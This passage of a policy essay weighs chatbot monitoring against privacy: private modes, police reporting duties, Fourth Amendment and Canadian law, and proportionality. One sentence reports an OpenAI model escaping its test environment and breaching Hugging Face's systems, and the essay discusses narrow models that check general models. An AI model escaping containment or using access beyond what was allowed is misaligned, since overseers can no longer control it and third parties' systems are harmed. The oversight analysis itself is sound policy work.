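| 0% | 0 | 450 | −450 |
| 20% | 60 | 270 | −210 |
| 45% | 135 | 45 | +90 |

With these invented numbers, the private service must catch at least 37.5% of its misusers to improve on having no such service. Confer and Incognito Chat report nobody, so by this measure they can only reduce detection, even if they improve privacy. Private Safety Processing could increase detection, but only if its signals are nearly as good as those from ordinary monitoring and lead to some action.

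A provider could measure the movement of users by adapting the randomised panel study suggested earlier, offering half the members a private mode instead of showing them a notice about monitoring. If the private mode reduces displacement, fewer people in that half than in the other half should be running local models at the end. The researchers would also need to record how many people switched from the ordinary mode to the private one.

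The catch rate needs a separate test, because nobody can count the misusers when nobody can read the chats. Independent testers could open accounts and run scripted conversations, some dangerous and some innocent, in both the private and the ordinary mode. Comparing the alerts would help them estimate *q* and the rate of false alarms without exposing any real user's chats. Some of the dangerous scripts should be spread over several weeks, because OpenAI built Private Safety Processing to find patterns of that kind.

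## The civil-liberty case and the case for oversight

Scripted tests could show how many misusers a private service catches, but not how much monitoring people should have to accept. The acceptable amount depends on what people tell chatbots, what the law already protects, and who suffers when a report to the police is wrong.

### Half-formed thoughts

The American law professor Neil Richards argues in *Intellectual Privacy* (2015) that people need "intellectual privacy", which is protection from surveillance while they read, think and try out ideas with those they trust. Without it, he argues, people avoid strange or unpopular ideas, and free speech suffers because they later have less to say in public. The fall in visits to Wikipedia's terrorism articles after the Snowden disclosures fits this argument.

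Chatbots make the argument stronger because a long conversation can reveal more than a search. A search for a divorce lawyer reveals an interest, but a conversation can also reveal the person's reasons, doubts and decision to stay married. People once kept such thoughts in a diary at home, where police would normally need a warrant to look for them.

Unlike a diary, however, a chatbot can help its user carry out a plan, suggest a better one, or encourage someone who was only fantasising. This is a good reason to check what a model gives its users, but a weaker reason to report what users confess to it.

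Encryption may not protect this kind of privacy completely. *What does privacy mean now*, a blog post, argues that people react to human-like technology as though a person were present, which discourages curiosity even when nobody can read the conversation. If so, a local model could inhibit people too. But people in DuckDuckGo's survey had told chatbots secrets they had told no one else, which suggests that many find a chatbot less inhibiting than a friend.

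### Watching models instead of people

Moxie Marlinspike, who built Confer so that he could not read its users' chats, thinks AI companies are monitoring the wrong thing. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on 10 October 2026 and published in November, he said these companies were building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger than any before it. He described software that scores everything users do for "badness" and sends the worst to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

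Schneier (2026) is right that the scale of monitoring is new. Websites have long collected records in bulk, but as he points out in *AI and Spying*, listening in on conversations still took work because somebody had to make sense of them. A language model can do that work for every user at once. Providers can reply that no person reads most chats, and that OpenAI made only about 200 police referrals in three months. Those facts describe how providers use the system now, and a future government could order other uses.

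Marlinspike wants AI companies to train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, then use them to check the general models. This suits cases in which the model itself misbehaves, such as the one Cowen raised in the interview, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Developers can also run these checks before they publish a model's weights, without any data about users.

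The proposal would also stop some people from misusing the model. If someone asks for ransomware, a narrow model could detect that the general model is about to supply it and block the answer. The company could record this as a fault in the model without recording who asked. The narrow model would still have to read the conversation, so users' privacy would depend on what the company kept afterwards.

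Marlinspike's proposal does much less about a person whose requests are harmless by themselves. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has bought a gun to kill his former girlfriend, then asks for the times of trains to her town. If the model urges him to get help and refuses to give the train times, it has behaved well, so a system that checks only for bad model behavior would not report the conversation, and he can look up the trains elsewhere. A hacker who divides an attack into ordinary programming tasks is similarly hard to catch. The proposal would therefore replace monitoring as a way to withhold dangerous help, but not as a way to identify dangerous people. Marlinspike may find that acceptable, and he also runs a service that competes on privacy.

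### What American law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, this protection generally does not cover information that someone has voluntarily given to a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

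*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that police generally need a warrant for such records, at least when they cover seven days or more. The majority stressed that the records revealed a great deal and that a phone creates them automatically whenever it is on.

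A history of chatbot conversations can reveal even more than a map of someone's movements. But users type their prompts deliberately, and they can live without a chatbot more easily than without a phone. A better precedent for prompts may be *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that people can expect the contents of their email to stay private from the government even though a company stores it. Prosecutors could answer that an email company only carries a message to somebody else, whereas an AI company receives the prompt and replies to it, like the recipient of a letter, who is free to show it to the police.

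Courts have only begun to consider chatbot logs. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge held that attorney–client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to the authorities. Whether police need a warrant for such logs is a separate question, but the same reasoning could weaken a user's claim that they expected their chats to be private.

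The Stored Communications Act has its own rules on when the government needs a warrant for stored messages, but the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have left in doubt whether the Act covers ChatGPT. If it does not, users would depend on the Constitution and on providers' policies, which providers can change.

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that voluntarily scans its users' prompts. If a law required the scanning, however, a court could treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence it found. This is one reason US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but not to look for it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court held that NCMEC, which receives those reports, had carried out a government search when it opened an email and attachments that the email provider had not viewed.

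### Code, weights and the right to compute

In 1995, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, sued the US government because export rules required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge ruled that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* therefore didn't settle the question, though people often cite it as if it had.

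Other courts have since agreed that code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court reasoned that programmers use code to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program that removed DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

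Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code does, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them as an argument. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others learn by studying them. If courts protect weights as they protected the DVD program, the government could restrict dangerous capabilities only if it showed that the restriction was no broader than necessary. A rule requiring approval to publish weights would be harder to defend, because American courts are especially suspicious of licences to publish.

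Some state legislators have tried to protect the user instead of the publisher. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, allows state and local government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A Montana law that made everyone log their local prompts would probably fail this test. The act does not bind Congress, so it would not stop federal rules on chips or weights. Legislators in other states, including Ohio, have proposed similar laws. Critics could fairly object that such laws make it harder to restrict local models before anyone knows how dangerous they will become.

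### *Podchasov v. Russia*

European human-rights law has dealt more directly with backdoors. In 2017, Russia's security service ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying it could not do so for "secret chats" without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

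The court ruled in February 2024 that Russia had violated his right to private life. It accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim but found that requiring services to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would affect people who were not suspected of anything. It also objected to rules that made services store everybody's messages for up to six months and gave the security service access without adequate safeguards against abuse.

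Russia had already left the Council of Europe, which runs the court, but the judgment matters for countries that remain, including Britain. Apple's supporters can cite it against the British order on encrypted backups. The British government can reply that it has never sought the unrestricted access that Russian law gave the security service. The ruling would also help a service such as Confer resist an order to copy every user's prompts. It would help users of ordinary ChatGPT less, because OpenAI can already read their prompts and could produce them without weakening any encryption.

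### Whether companies must call the police

One argument for compulsory reporting comes from the families of people killed at Tumbler Ridge. In lawsuits filed on 29 April 2026, they accuse OpenAI's leaders of keeping quiet because a report would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). Survivors had filed 30 more suits by early September, The New York Times (2026) reported. No court has ruled on the alleged motive, but a company does have commercial reasons to avoid such publicity, which is a good argument against letting it set the reporting threshold alone. British Columbia's then premier, David Eby, wanted one national threshold for all AI companies, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported.

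In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues against a duty to report. He accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He warns that low reporting thresholds would expose innocent people to police investigations, and that the same rule could spread to email, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. He would start by making companies publish their thresholds and how many reports they make each year, and set common standards only if those thresholds proved too strict.

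CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* adds that a company sees only fragments of a person's life. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats. This is a strong reason not to trust a company's judgement of danger, but a report might have helped, because the police could have combined the chats with what they already knew.

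The same article warns that a legal duty would encourage companies to report ambiguous conversations. A company that wants to minimise its costs will report whenever

chance that the threat is real × fine for missing it > cost of reporting

US law fines the largest providers up to $850,000 for failing to report child abuse material. If a similar fine applied to threats and each report cost $100 to prepare, a provider would expect to save money by reporting whenever the chance of a real threat was above about 1 in 8,500. The incentive would be weaker if the law punished only deliberate failures, but even a much smaller fine would encourage providers to report too much.

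Van Dort proposes reducing the problem by sending reports to a tip line, where independent experts would decide whether to tell the police. These experts would have no commercial reason to hide a threat or to pass on every doubtful case. After *Ackerman*, though, an American tip line might need a warrant to read more of a conversation than the company's own staff had read. Van Dort also points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires large online platforms to tell the authorities about serious threats to life or safety, though it is less clear that this duty covers a private conversation with a model.

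Canada's government chose something close to Geist's approach. Its Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would not force companies to report users to the police. According to Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, companies would have to disclose how many reports they made, in what circumstances, and any criteria they use to decide when to report. After five years, a review would recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would also issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

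The disclosures would let the public compare companies' reporting thresholds, but not judge how accurate the reports were. The social media clauses quoted in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* do not require companies to disclose how many of the people they reported turned out to be dangerous. Companies may not know this number, so the police would have to supply it. The same clauses forbid a company from telling users that it has reported them. If this rule applied to chatbots, it would conflict with the disclosure log that Shiina and colleagues propose.

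The bill does more about the conversation itself. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This could help an angry or suicidal person without sending their words to anyone. A determined attacker could ignore the interruption, and it would annoy someone writing a thriller. The service would also need software to detect intent in every user's messages, although the government says the bill would not require proactive monitoring of all harmful content.

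The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil-liberties group has republished, raises concerns that the "crisis service" could be the police and that people will stop discussing terrorism, crime or mental illness. The first concern seems overstated, since the bill has the chatbot refer the user to the service, not report the user to it. The second is reasonable if people do not understand this difference.

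None of this is law yet. The bill was before a parliamentary committee on 1 December, and DLA Piper expects that it may take years for all its provisions to come into force (*An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026). Political pressure has grown. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija could not establish whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

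American states have concentrated on how chatbots treat their users. California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions require companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. New Jersey's bill A5607 would make chatbot companies liable for harm. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* questions the bill's effect on privacy, though the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, supports the bill.

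Liability could produce much the same result as a reporting law. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. If courts extended that duty to chatbots, companies would have a strong financial reason to monitor more closely. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a therapist is trained to judge danger and has met the patient.

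### Who bears the mistakes

Wrong reports would probably not fall evenly. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software trained to detect offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets written in African American English. A classifier for threats could make similar mistakes with slang, rap lyrics or a second language. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.2% of one group and 0.1% of everyone else. If the group makes up 10% of users, its share of the false flags is

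(0.1 × 0.2%) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 0.1%) ≈ 18%

A police visit is also more dangerous for some people, such as those in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI worried that officers arriving unannounced could cause "distress" to a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson PC, a law firm that sues the company.

The harm from missed threats also falls unevenly. The intended victims in the Florida and Brazilian cases were a former girlfriend and an eight-year-old boy. Neither could have protected themselves by choosing a different chatbot. Fairness is therefore a reason to measure and correct errors for each group, but it does not by itself show that providers should stop reporting.

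Access to privacy is also unequal. Someone with technical skill and the money for a suitable computer can run a model at home and keep their questions private, while a poorer person with the same illness or legal trouble types them into a free chatbot. Restricting local models would remove that advantage without giving the poorer person any privacy. Private hosted services would help the poorer person more, because they work on an ordinary phone.

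### One test for four measures

Courts in Canada and Europe often judge a restriction on rights by its proportionality. The restriction must have a legitimate aim and help achieve it, no less intrusive measure should work about as well, and the benefit must justify the harm to people's rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) states a similar standard for searches, which should intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. These rules bind governments, but they are also useful for judging a company's choices.

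Preventing murder and child abuse is a legitimate aim, so the four measures differ on the other questions.

| Measure | Does it work? | Is there a less intrusive way? | Does the benefit justify the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider monitoring | Sometimes, at an unknown rate | Software checks with short retention and little human review | Yes, in a narrow form |
| Compulsory reporting of threats | Possibly, but with many false reports | Published thresholds, referral to crisis services, expert review | Not yet shown |
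| Key escrow | Only if there is a record and already a suspect | Searching the suspect's own device | No |
| Client-side scanning | Fairly well for known images, badly for conversations | Blocking or blurring without a report | No for conversations, disputed for known images |

The best arguments for provider monitoring are that people choose to send their prompts to the company and that monitoring has stopped some real crimes. These arguments do not justify everything providers do with the text. Checking for a pattern over several weeks, for example, does not require keeping classifier scores for seven years, as Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed. A provider that can get similar results from a system like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing should also have to explain why its staff need to read the chats.

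A narrow duty to report explicit and imminent threats would be easier to defend than a general one. It would mostly cover cases that OpenAI and Anthropic say they already report, so it would mainly affect companies that are less careful. A lower threshold might have required a report on the Tumbler Ridge account, but it would also lead to reports on many more people like the thriller writer. It might also reduce detection by giving people who plan crimes another reason to use a local model.

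Escrow would matter most for services such as Confer, where a key could open a suspect's saved conversations. But it would also put every other user's conversations at risk, which was the deciding issue in *Podchasov*. Signal (2024) adds that a backdoor built for one country weakens the network everywhere.

Client-side scanning is hardest to judge for photos. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is proportionate, depending on whether they trust the law to keep the list of images it searches for narrow or expect governments to extend it. There is less room for disagreement about AI conversations, because a scanner would report some innocent people, and anyone planning a crime could delete the scanner.
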